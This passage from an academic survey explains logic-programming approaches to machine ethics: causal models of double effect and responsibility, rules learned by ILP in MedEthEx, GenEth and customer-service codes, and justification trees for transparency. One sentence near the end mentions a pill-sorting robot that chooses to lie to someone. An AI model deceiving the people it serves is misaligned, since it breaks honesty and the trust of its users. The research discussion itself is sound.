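Act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the best total consequences, switches from Gamma to Alpha between the two theories, although each treatment's outcomes stay the same. It switches because patients in the "unchanged" column now count as people whose right to life the doctor respected, which makes the treatment with the fewest deaths the best. Double effect rejects Gamma under both theories because the deaths are the means to 30 of the cures, but its verdict on Alpha depends on the totals. The framework seems more useful for locating disagreements than for either verdict. Two doctors who disagreed about Alpha could use it to discover that they agreed about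 the facts and about double effect, and disagreed only about how to count patients whom the treatment did not help.

The model omits the option of giving no treatment. If the modeller added it as an action that leaves all 100 patients unchanged, it would score 100 on the right to life, and act utilitarianism would require the doctor to treat nobody.

The Kantian module is the least convincing. Kant's formula forbids using people merely as a means, but the encoded rule forbids any action that affects somebody in a way the agent did not aim at. So it rejects both Alpha and Gamma, although only Gamma uses some patients to save others. It would even reject a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. Berreby and colleagues note that theirs is only one of many possible translations of these principles. A modular design makes a bad translation easy to replace if somebody notices it.

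### Omissions and other people's choices

Robots can also do wrong by failing to act, and other people's choices often come between an action and its result. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) extends the causal model to multi-step plans and treats a failure to act as an event, provided the agent could have acted. It also distinguishes effects on automatic events from effects on choices.

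| | Automatic event | Somebody's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to bring it about | causes | enables |
| Stops it | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

This scheme does not fully cover the care robot. By telling the nurse, the robot enables the nurse to act, and the nurse's action may prevent the harm. Berreby and colleagues mention cases like this but leave open whether the agent who enables the action also counts as preventing the harm, because they think the answer needs further philosophical argument. The robot's main decision is whether to tell the nurse, so its builders would have to supply that argument.

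Once the program has found a causal relation between a choice and an outcome, four more tests help determine how much responsibility the agent has.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only this choice had been different, would the outcome have been different? | A drunk driver would not have crashed if he had stayed at home |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to the outcome? | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use early and stopped it |
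| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, would the outcome have been unavoidable anyway? | Somebody else would have kept the money that a passer-by found on the floor |
| Elicited necessity | Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen |

Extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility, and the other three properties tend to increase it. But as Berreby and colleagues point out, a gangster who commits a murder on his boss's orders is still guilty even if another member of the gang would have done it.

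### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

Sarmiento, Bourgne, Ganascia and colleagues deal with overdetermination, where more than one factor would have been enough to produce the harm. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* defines causation by formalising a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright (not the Wright who wrote about rightful machines), and they extend this definition. On the usual reading of the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it.

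In one example, a village takes its water from a polluted lake. One factory makes connected speakers and another makes life-saving medicines, and the waste from either is enough to make the water untreatable. If both start production at once, the "would it have happened anyway?" test counts neither as a cause, because the other alone would have cut off the water, while Wright's test counts both. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only its waste is the cause, because the village has already lost its water when the other waste arrives.

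In the second version, the 2015 program would wrongly count both factories as responsible if a modeller listed untreatable water as an effect of each discharge, because it does not check whether the water was already untreatable. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their ASP translation is sound and complete, so the solver finds every causal relation that their definition implies and no others. The proof covers worlds in which time moves in steps and every action has only one possible outcome.

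All this work has been demonstrated on thought experiments rather than in field trials, and a programmer who knows the expected verdict can adjust the encoding until the program produces it. Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge that such problems have few relevant factors, few possible actions and outcomes that are certain. They contrast these problems with deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory, where the ethics change if many people are allergic to it, and change again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. They consider existing programs far from able to handle such complexity.

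### Counterfactuals in logic programs outside ASP

Pereira and Saptawijaya have also moved beyond labelling killings by hand. Their *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* describes two systems they developed. The older, ACORDA, uses abduction, a search for hypotheses that would explain an observation or achieve a goal. In the trolley problem, the hypotheses are the available actions and the goal is to save the five. Constraints first exclude actions that involve intentional killing, and preferences then select the remaining option with the fewest deaths. ACORDA computes stable models, as ASP does.

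Their later system, QUALM, uses XSB Prolog instead of ASP. XSB Prolog stores the answers to queries in tables for reuse. To decide whether a harm is a means or a side effect, QUALM evaluates a counterfactual in which the harm does not happen. If the agent would then have failed to achieve the goal, the harm was a means, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the action.

In one example, an agent diverts the train on a foggy day onto a side track that looks straight, where a heavy man is standing. As far as the agent knows, the five people would be safe even if the train missed the man, so his death is a side effect and the action is permissible. When the fog clears, the agent sees that the side track loops back towards the five and that only the man's body stopped the train. The five would have been hit if the train had missed him, so his death was a means of saving them and the action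 is now judged impermissible. QUALM can represent both judgments, so the agent can say that its action was permissible given what it knew then, but that it would not have done the same with its present knowledge. Berreby's 2015 program does not distinguish the facts from an agent's beliefs about them.

Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the train even when the agent knows about the loop. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows this by distinguishing acting *because* an effect will occur from acting *in order that* it occurs. In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira contrast this with a case where the loop is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it. The doctrines of double and triple effect both forbid the push because the agent performs an extra action to put the man in the train's path.

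The counterfactual test has trouble with overdetermination. If two heavy men are standing on the loop and either could stop the train, the five would survive even if the train missed one of the men. Neither man's death is then necessary to save the five, so the test classifies both deaths as side effects, and killing two men becomes permissible even though killing one was not. A programmer could fix this by also testing what would have happened if the train had missed both men, but would have to anticipate the problem. Tracing the actual chain of events, as Berreby and Sarmiento do, is more promising.

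### Who supplies the intention

Berreby and colleagues equate intending a harm with using it as a means, so the same rules cover two conditions of the doctrine. But people can also intend side effects. If the agent at the switch hates the person on the side track and diverts the train to kill them, the doctrine forbids the action, but the program permits it because the events are the same whatever the motive. In the 2017 framework, the modeller can declare the aim of an action, but only the Kantian rule uses this information. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge there that they handle intention only implicitly.

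Having to declare an agent's intention outright is a bigger problem when a program judges people than it is for a robot whose builders wrote its goals, because the builders can look up what the robot was trying to do. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a program for a jury that has not seen whether a man on a bridge pushed someone deliberately. The program calculates the probability that he did from evidence, such as whether he was running and whether the bridge was slippery, and a guilty verdict requires a probability of 0.95. This improves on declaring the intention outright, but someone still has to supply the probabilities that connect the evidence to the intention.

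A more serious problem is that the verdict can depend on how the modeller divides up events. In the 2015 program, a crash is one event that both stops the train and kills people. A modeller could just as reasonably write two events, a collision that stops the train and a death that the collision causes. Because the collision then violates no right by itself and the death prevents nothing, no means-and-end rule applies, and pushing the onlooker off the bridge becomes permissible.

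Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. An agent can nearly always claim to have needed only the victim's body, not the death. The modeller could block the result by adding a right not to be hit by a train, but that is another moral decision. Berreby and colleagues hoped to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They partly succeeded, since nobody has to label each killing, but the choice between two seemingly harmless descriptions can still determine the verdict.

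### When the theories disagree

The table of treatments lists eight theories but gives no way to choose among them. Berreby and colleagues say that their framework assesses actions but does not address what the agent does with the assessment. An ethics committee could use the framework for assessment alone, but a robot would also have to decide how to act on the results.

Counting the theories that support each option would not help much, because the result depends on which good is chosen. With helpfulness as the good, Beta and Gamma are each supported by four theories, but with the right to life, Alpha has the most support, with six. The count also partly reflects which theories the researchers decided to encode, since five of the eight are consequentialist.

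The builders could instead let someone with authority choose. Saptawijaya and Pereira illustrate this with a robot that must rescue a princess guarded by a ninja and a giant spider. Under a utilitarian rule, which requires a good chance of survival, the robot decides to fight the ninja. The princess objects to killing humans and adds a rule against it. This leaves the robot with no acceptable option, so it abandons the mission. She then adds a knight's rule to save her whatever the danger, and the robot fights the spider and dies. The program handles each change of rule correctly, but the princess makes all the choices and learns what her rules imply only by watching the robot follow them.

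### The cost of working out consequences

Stenseke lists the hardness of morality among three grand challenges for machine ethics, and his thesis includes a 2024 paper on how computational resources enable and constrain ethical decisions. The trolley problem shows little of this difficulty, since it has two actions and a handful of steps. Berreby and colleagues admit that other logic-programming tools could have handled most of their 2015 program.

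The number of possibilities becomes a difficulty once an agent compares plans. A robot with four possible actions each minute has 4¹⁰ plans for the next ten minutes, or just over a million, not counting anyone else's choices. The 2018 tests for cruciality and necessity examine every combination of choices that could follow, and 30 independent yes-or-no choices give more than a billion combinations. The way the printed program numbers its simulations limits it to three changed choices per scenario.

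Some moral theories take less computation to apply than others. Under act utilitarianism, the robot must compare every option, so it cannot be sure that a plan is permissible until it has considered all the others. Under a code of conduct or the doctrine of double effect, it can assess each plan separately and stop at the first one that passes. This is a practical argument for such theories, though not a reason to think them true. Even with these theories, the robot must predict what each plan will cause.

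The objection applies only to exact evaluation, and people do not evaluate consequences exactly either. A robot could ignore unlikely events or stop its simulation after a fixed time. But somebody has to choose the cutoff, and the choice can change the verdict. If the serious harm from missing the dose in Case B occurs overnight, a robot that simulates only the next hour will find no harm and respect the refusal.

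## Learning explicit moral rules from decided cases

If a hospital wants written rules but its staff cannot state them, it could collect the staff's decisions about particular refusals and have a program search for rules that fit those decisions. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning of this kind. Like case-based reasoning, ILP starts from decided cases, but it produces general logical rules, whereas a precedent constrains later decisions without anyone stating a general rule. An answer-set solver can run the learned rules if the learner writes them in the right form.

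### How a program finds a rule

An ILP program works from three inputs.

- **Positive examples** are statements that the rules should imply, for instance that the robot should tell the nurse in Case B.
- **Negative examples** are statements that the rules should not imply, for instance that the robot should tell the nurse in Case A.
- **Background knowledge** contains the facts of each case and any rules that people have already written.

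If B is the background knowledge, E⁺ the positive examples and E⁻ the negative ones, the program searches for a hypothesis H, which is a set of rules, such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". A hypothesis covers an example if the hypothesis and the background knowledge together imply the example. It is complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. It generalises if it also covers cases outside the examples. Here are four candidate rules for the care robot.

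| Candidate rule | Covers B? | Covers A? | Tell the nurse in Case C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tell_nurse(X) :- refuses(X).` | yes | yes | yes |
| `tell_nurse(case_b).` | yes | no | no |
| `tell_nurse(X) :- serious_harm(X).` | yes | no | no |
| `tell_nurse(X) :- refuses(X), not informed(X).` | yes | no | yes |

The rule about all refusals is too general, and the rule that names Case B applies only to that case. The other two are complete, consistent and general, but they give different results for Case C, where the harm is mild and nobody has recorded whether the patient is informed. Two decided cases are not enough to determine which rule the staff had in mind. The builders need either more cases or a preference for some rules over others, such as shorter ones.

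Builders also restrict the search with mode declarations, which list the terms that may appear in the head and body of a rule. If "polite" is not on the list, the program cannot learn that politeness matters. This prevents a silly rule about politeness, but it also keeps the program from discovering a consideration its builders forgot.

### MedEthEx: four cases and one principle

MedEthEx, the adviser for healthcare workers, was an early use of ILP in ethics. Its designers started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides them. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that people could then justify doing whatever they liked by declaring the convenient duty the strongest. They propose to learn a procedure for resolving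 these conflicts from cases on which ethicists agree.

MedEthEx is limited to one type of dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for each of three relevant duties.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 0, −1 or −2, depending on how much preventable harm will follow | 0, 1 or 2 |
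| Do good | 0, −1 or −2, depending on how much quality of life the patient will miss | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Respect autonomy | 2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, 1 if not | −1 |

To make a fully autonomous decision, a patient must be competent, understand the situation, and be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

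In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him without it. Anderson and colleagues hold that the healthcare worker should accept the refusal, rather than try again to change his mind, because the decision is fully autonomous. They gave the program four cases of this kind as positive examples and created four negative ones by swapping the two actions. The program learned that a healthcare worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a major benefit.

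In terms of the scores, let Δ be the score for trying again minus the score for accepting. The program recommends trying again if

Δautonomy ≥ −2 and (Δharm ≥ 1 or Δgood ≥ 3),

where "harm" stands for the duty to avoid it. For the antibiotic, Δautonomy is −1 − 2 = −3, so the program accepts the refusal however great the harm.

Case C is a useful test because it is unclear whether the patient's decision is informed. Suppose the worker therefore scores autonomy as 1.

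| Duty | Accept | Try again | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Do good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The principle recommends trying again. If the worker had assumed that the patient understood the choice, Δautonomy would have been −3 and the program would have recommended accepting the refusal. The principle also conflicts with the decision in Case B if that patient's refusal was fully autonomous, because under the principle no amount of harm justifies challenging such a refusal. The people who decided Case B and the ethicists behind MedEthEx may have different views about autonomy.

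Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because fixed weights cannot express how these duties interact. Two cases are enough to show this. Let h and a be the weights for avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and suppose no benefit is at stake.

1. If the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm, the worker should try again. The differences are 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy, so 2h must be greater than 2a, which means that h > a.
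2. If the decision is fully autonomous and accepting it would do severe harm, the worker should accept. The differences are 4 and −3, so 4h must be less than 3a, which means that h < ¾a.

No positive weights satisfy both conditions, but the learned principle can because it treats full autonomy as a barrier instead of another quantity to add.

The principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases, but the right answers came from the same sources as the training cases, namely a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's own ethicist. The result shows that those judgments follow a simple pattern that can be learned from four well-chosen cases, but not that other ethicists would agree with them. With only 18 cases, an ethicist could also have decided each one by hand.

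EthEl, the program that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, uses the same principle, but with notifying an overseer, such as a doctor, in place of trying again. The overseer enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cost the patient, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, with similar figures for the lost benefit. EthEl updates the scores as time passes and notifies the overseer when that becomes the better action under the principle. It therefore notifies the overseer sooner about a dose that becomes urgent within an hour than about one that can wait until morning.

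The reuse is questionable, though, because trying again leaves the decision with the patient, while notifying a doctor involves someone who may pressure them. The principle also depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, but none of those inputs concerns why the patient is refusing.

### GenEth: learning the vocabulary along with the rule

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) removed both restrictions. It starts without any features or duties and acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist. For each case, the ethicist names the morally relevant features, says how strongly they are present in each of the two actions, and chooses the better action. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action, and to minimise it if it is present in the worse one.

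The paper's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The program learns from the first two cases as follows.

1. A driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist judges that the car should not take control. The two options score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control scores 2 more on respect for autonomy. GenEth records the differences as (0, 0, 2).
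2. It swaps the actions to produce a negative case, (0, 0, −2).
3. It begins with the most general principle, which has the lowest possible bound for every duty, (−2, −2, −2). Every pair of actions satisfies this principle, so it covers both cases.
4. It raises the bounds until the principle no longer covers the negative case. Raising the one for autonomy to −1 is enough. An action now counts as preferable if Δautonomy ≥ −1.
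5. In the next case, a driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take control. The differences are (0, 2, −2), which the current principle fails to cover.
6. GenEth tightens the existing clause and adds another. An action is now preferable if Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or if Δlane ≥ 1. This covers both positive cases and neither negative one.

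A third case, in which a driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital, adds two features: keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. After six cases, GenEth had produced the following principle, in which each term stands for the difference between two actions in how well they satisfy a duty.

```
   lane >= 1
or collision >= 1
or harm >= 1
or speed >= 1 and harm >= -1
or lane >= -1 and autonomy >= -1 and speed >= -1 and harm >= -1
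```

"Collision" and "harm" stand for the duties to prevent them. The fourth line lets the car stop a driver from speeding unless speeding does much more to protect somebody from harm.

When two cases have identical scores but opposite decisions, GenEth prompts the ethicist for a difference between them, which can be a new feature or a finer scale for an existing one. Suppose somebody enters the antibiotic case and then a version of Case B with the same scores, in which the robot should tell the nurse. The ethicist might reply that a refusal based on lifelong religious belief deserves more respect than one based on a passing mood, and GenEth would add a feature for this. If the ethicist can find no relevant difference, one of the decisions is probably wrong. A person working alone could easily miss such a contradiction, especially with dozens of cases.

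Six cases are very few for this vocabulary, however. The scores allow 9 possible differences for three of the duties and 5 for the other two, which makes 18,225 combinations, and it isn't hard to find one where the principle fails. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid hitting a person, and the car could take control and steer back, killing that person. The first line of the principle makes taking control preferable because it is better for staying in lane, and the third line makes leaving the driver in control preferable because it is better for preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other.

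Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases does not cover every interaction between the duties. Adding this case would fix the problem, since GenEth would then have to put a limit on harm in the line about lanes, but somebody has to think of the case first. The learning procedure guarantees completeness and consistency only for the training cases.

### A robot that ranks its actions

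Anderson and Anderson intend such principles to control a robot's behaviour from moment to moment, and they have used GenEth to develop one for Nao, a small humanoid robot, in eldercare. A care robot built this way might be able to charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication or notify the nurse.

1. It scores each available action on each duty, given the current situation.
2. It applies the principle to pairs of actions and sorts them from most to least preferable.
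3. It performs an action from the top of the list. If several are tied, any of them will do.
4. It repeats the process as the scores change. A low battery can move charging to the top, and an overdue dose can replace it with the reminder.

The principle determines even routine choices, because Anderson and Anderson think these choices have an ethical aspect. For example, a robot that stays awake when it could sleep uses more energy and wears out sooner.

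The approach is called case-supported because the robot can trace a choice to the clause that produced it, and that clause to the training cases behind it. A nurse who disagrees with the robot could therefore find out which earlier judgment to dispute.

Sorting actions requires a principle that orders them coherently. The lane example would produce a tie between two actions that are plainly not equal, and the robot could then pick either. A computer can easily check 18,225 combinations, so a builder could search for such ties before using the robot and ask an ethicist about the worst of them.

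### Comparing GenEth with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the system's. The questions covered reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All of them agreed with it on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11.

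| Ethicists | Answers | Agreed with the system | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 140 | 123 | 88% |
| The project's own ethicist | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| The other four | 112 | 95 | 85% |

One of the five was the project's ethicist, so the figure for the other four is more informative. Those four disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven answers.

About 60% of the questions were also training cases. GenEth always reproduces the decisions it was trained on, so those questions test whether other ethicists share the training judgments. Only the remaining 11 or so test whether the principle generalises. In assisted driving, two of the eight questions were new, and one of them concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit.

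Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Agreement would probably rise, but the test would also become easier, because the questions would point out relevant features that people facing a real dilemma have to notice for themselves.

The ethicists disagreed with the system most about reconsidering a refused treatment, MedEthEx's dilemma. This is surprising, since the team had chosen biomedical ethics in 2006 partly because its experts agree with each other more than experts in other areas of applied ethics do.

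### Learning what counts as unethical in customer service

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi use ILP to help judge whether an employee's or chatbot's answer to a customer breaks a company's code of ethics. Such codes contain general words like "honesty" and "accuracy", which have the open texture that McLaren found in engineering ethics, and nobody can write enough intermediate rules to apply them to every conversation. Their system uses ASP to represent the facts and the few rules that people can write in advance, such as the rule that an incorrect answer is unethical, and ILP to learn the missing rules from dialogues that a person has annotated.

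Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, give the example of an employee who tells a customer that a product is environmentally friendly when this is irrelevant to the customer's question. They count the answer as unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract a buyer. The learning program, XHAIL, received three positive examples and two negative ones. It starts with very specific rules and shortens them, unlike GenEth, which starts with a general principle and narrows it.

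1. It lists the conclusions that need an explanation, which here are the three answers marked as unethical.
2. For each one, it builds a rule that contains every true condition the mode declarations allow.
3. It replaces the particular answers with variables and deletes as many conditions as it can while still covering the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

The result, after about 1.7 seconds, was this rule.

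```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

The printed examples do not justify the whole rule. All three unethical answers were sensitive slogans and were irrelevant, while both acceptable answers were neither. A rule with only one of these conditions would have fitted just as well, and XHAIL is supposed to prefer shorter rules. But "irrelevant answers are unethical" would wrongly cover harmless small talk, and "sensitive slogans are unethical" would wrongly cover a truthful reply to a customer who had asked about the environment. An annotated example of either kind would have shown which conditions are needed.

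With two more scenarios, XHAIL learned three rules in 9.4 seconds. The added rules forbid criticising a competitor's product, even truthfully, and giving one client's information to another without authorisation. The final search took most of that time, and Dyoub and colleagues say that XHAIL scales poorly with more examples. It also has to relearn everything whenever someone adds a case.

They therefore switched to ILED, a learner that revises its current rules as new examples arrive. In *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020) show ILED learning from five annotated answers about products for losing weight or removing hair.

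| Answer | Makes a claim? | Verified certificate? | Annotation | An answer is unethical if... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | (no change) |
| 3 | no | yes | not unethical | it has no certificate |
| 4 | yes | yes | not unethical | (no change) |
| 5 | no | no | not unethical | it makes a claim and has no certificate |

After one example, the program treats every answer as unethical, and it starts to distinguish between answers only when it is given acceptable ones. The fifth example matters most because, without it, the program would classify an employee's answer as unethical even if the employee had made no claim and so had nothing to certify. The five examples justify both conditions in the final rule.

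```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), claim(X), notverifiedcertificate(X).
```

The company can then use the rule in its ASP program. When an answer describes a product as a healthy way to lose weight and there is no certificate for this claim, the interface shows the verdict "unethical" and lists the claim and the missing certificate as the justification.

A single annotation can also remove a moral consideration from the learned rule. In an earlier example, Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach a chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers through fear or sadness, or to spread false beliefs about a product. One answer exploited the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer marked it as acceptable. ILED then produced a rule against spreading false beliefs that didn't mention emotions. The trainer may have meant to allow a harmless emotional appeal, but the vocabulary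 had only one term for harmless and manipulative appeals. A manager who read the rule could see that it left out emotions.

These experiments show that the method can produce sensible rules from a few tidy examples, but not how often those rules would be right about real conversations. Dyoub and colleagues report running times for XHAIL but no accuracy on unseen dialogues, and they left a test in a real chat for later. In *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*, Lisi (2020) likewise describes the tests as preliminary. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues have since built an application that monitors customer-service chats for breaches of a company's code.

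In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues take a first step towards using ILP to explain agents already trained by reinforcement learning. Here the rules describe what an agent does and do not control it.

### Whether the inputs already contain the moral judgment

A sceptic could say that all these programs learn very little ethics, because people make the moral judgements when they choose the features and assign the scores. In 9 of MedEthEx's 18 cases, for example, the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and the answer is then always to accept it. The worker who enters a 2 for autonomy has therefore settled the case before the program runs. The learned principle does not help with the hard question of whether a frightened patient in pain is deciding freely.

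In a related criticism, Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2, and they see no clear basis for the numbers. Part of this criticism is mistaken, because they describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties, which better describes an earlier program, W.D. Their own system uses facts about the conversation instead of scores, but "sensitive slogan" and "relevant" are hardly neutral descriptions, because an annotator who marks a remark as an irrelevant sensitive slogan has already come close to calling it unethical.

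Anderson and colleagues partly address the problem with MedEthEx's interface, which presents questions about the case and calculates the scores from the user's answers, using knowledge that the designers obtained from ethicists. A worker could answer questions about pain or outside pressure without picking a number for autonomy. This moves the judgment to the choice of questions and the method of converting answers into scores. It is an improvement because ethicists can check the questions once and every user gets the same ones.

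For GenEth, Anderson and Anderson reply that the representation is not fixed in advance. Features and scales grow as cases require them, and the program starts without any particular duty built in. They also argue that the aim is to isolate what is ethically relevant in a decision, so they want a short list of features. In their view, time and probability affect the values of features but are not features themselves, and other parts of the system can deal with them.

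The reply shows that the programmer does not impose the vocabulary, but the ethicist still supplies it. The sceptic seems right that most of the judgment lies in choosing that vocabulary, but wrong to conclude that the learning adds nothing. People who agree on the features can be unable to say how to weigh them against each other. The program turns their decisions into an explicit rule for doing so, which they can examine, and it can also reveal that two of their decisions conflict.

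### Whether agreement limits the method to easy cases

Anderson and colleagues admit that the method can learn only what the experts agree on. Ethicists agree most readily about cases that are not very hard, so a program trained on those cases might be useful mainly for decisions that people can already make without advice.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm*, argue that ethics looks more contested than it is because people discuss the difficult issues and forget the resolved ones. They expect agreement in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work. In the GenEth paper, they add that people will find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists do disagree, Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make the decision. GenEth can still help the ethicists by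 showing whether they differ about which features are relevant, to what degree each is present, or how much weight each should get.

Easy cases are worth studying because a robot that handles thousands of ordinary refusals correctly would be useful even if it never resolved a dilemma that divides philosophers. A machine can also easily make mistakes in cases that people find easy.

The proposal to keep machines out of contested decisions is harder to carry out, because a learned principle applies to any case someone can score, and its output doesn't show whether ethicists would disagree about that case. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a future version might attach a probability to each clause, based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A robot could then refer a case to a person when the relevant clause had weak support. However, this would identify only disagreements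 already present in the training cases.

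## What transparency means and what these systems provide

Supporters of logic in machine ethics often present their programs as transparent. Dyoub and colleagues write that people can easily understand logic rules, and Calegari (2023), in *Explainable and Ethical AI*, presents logic-based technologies as a remedy for opaque AI. But "transparent" can refer to at least four properties.

1. A person can read the rules or cases that the program stores.
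2. The program gives an account of a single decision that a person can follow.
3. The account is faithful, which means that it reports what actually produced the decision.
4. The account contains a reason that morally justifies the decision.

A program can have any of the first three without the next. A hospital could print out its robot's rules for every nurse to read, but if the robot's only output in Case B is "tell_nurse", the nurses have to work out which rules produced it. The builders might attach a fixed message to each decision, so that the robot displays "Missing this dose would do serious harm" whenever it sends for a nurse. Anyone can follow that message, but it is not faithful, because the robot would display it even if a rule about visiting hours had triggered the call. A robot that respects refusals from polite patients could faithfully report that it did so because they were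 polite, but their politeness would not justify the decision.

An unfaithful account can also give a good moral reason. Serious harm is a good reason to tell the nurse, so nobody would suspect the fixed message, but the staff would object at once to the report about politeness. A faithful account of a bad reason is more useful for finding faults than a convincing account of a reason that played no part in the decision.

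### Explaining a decision with a precedent

A case-based program can explain a decision by citing an earlier case and listing how the two cases are alike and how they differ, as Truth-Teller's texts do for pairs of dilemmas. If the care robot used the reason model in Case C, its account might contain these points.

- The robot respected the refusal because the staff respected the refusal in Case A.
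- In both cases, the patient is competent and missing the dose does mild harm.
- The patient in Case A was informed, and nobody has recorded whether this patient is. However, the staff did not give that as their reason in Case A.

This account is faithful because the system used the ranking from Case A to rule out telling the nurse. A critic can also dispute specific parts of it, such as the decision in Case A or the reason recorded for it.

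A program that copies the decision of the most similar case can produce text that looks just as good but explains less. In a new Case E, the patient is competent and informed, and missing the dose does serious harm. Case E matches Case A on information and Case B on harm. The program might measure the distance between two cases by adding up the weights of the features that differ.

| Weights | Distance to Case A | Distance to Case B | Decision |
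|---|---|---|---|
| information 3, harm 2 | 2 | 3 | respect the refusal |
| information 2, harm 3 | 3 | 2 | tell the nurse |

With the weights in the first row, the robot would cite Case A, list the shared features and add that the harm is more serious this time. This explanation would be true, but it would omit the weights, which determined the decision. The reason model would leave Case E open, because no precedent weighs serious harm against competence and information together.

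The builders could display the weights, but a nurse would still want to know why information should count for more than harm. If a learning algorithm set the weights, the only answer may be that they fitted the data. The pill-sorting robot of Chen and colleagues is even harder to explain, because its choice to lie to somebody ultimately depended on a random number.

### Building a proof tree

For Case B, an answer-set solver returns the set {refuses, competent, serious_harm, overridden, tell_nurse}. It does not provide even a precedent, or show which members of the set depend on which. Fandinno and Schulz (2018) point out in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* that solvers guess and check, so the only immediate answer to why a set is a solution is that it meets the definition of an answer set. That answer is not the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the European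 Union's data protection law requires for some automated decisions.

Researchers have built several tools to reconstruct the missing reasons. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, 2008) uses a graph to explain why a statement is true or false in a given answer set. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes how s(CASP), the system that Gupta and colleagues use, builds a justification tree while it answers a query. For Case B, s(CASP) would work as follows.

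1. A person asks whether "tell_nurse" holds.
2. The tool finds the rule with that conclusion and checks its condition, "overridden".
3. It finds the rule for "overridden" and checks "serious_harm", which is a fact, so the search ends.
4. It prints the steps, using a sentence that the builders have written for each term.

```
the robot should tell the nurse, because
    something overrides the refusal, because
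        missing the dose does serious harm.
```

The nurse may also ask why the robot did not respect the refusal. s(CASP) can produce an answer because it automatically generates "dual rules", which cover the ways a conclusion can fail. The rule for "respect" has three conditions, so it has three dual rules.

```
not respect :- not refuses.
not respect :- refuses, not competent.
not respect :- refuses, competent, overridden.
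```

In Case B, the last of these applies.

```
there is no evidence that the robot should respect the refusal, because
    the patient refuses the dose, and
    the patient is competent, and
    something overrides the refusal, because
        missing the dose does serious harm.
```

The lines about refusal and competence appear because the tool goes through the conditions of the original rule in order until it reaches the one that fails. They are not reasons against respecting the refusal, and a nurse without training in logic could find their inclusion confusing.

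"There is no evidence that" is the tool's standard wording for default negation, and it is particularly useful in the tree for Case A.

```
the robot should respect the refusal, because
    the patient refuses the dose, and
    the patient is competent, and
    there is no evidence that something overrides the refusal, because
        there is no evidence that missing the dose does serious harm.
```

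The last line would be the same if nobody had recorded the harm at all. An attentive nurse could notice the wording and check.

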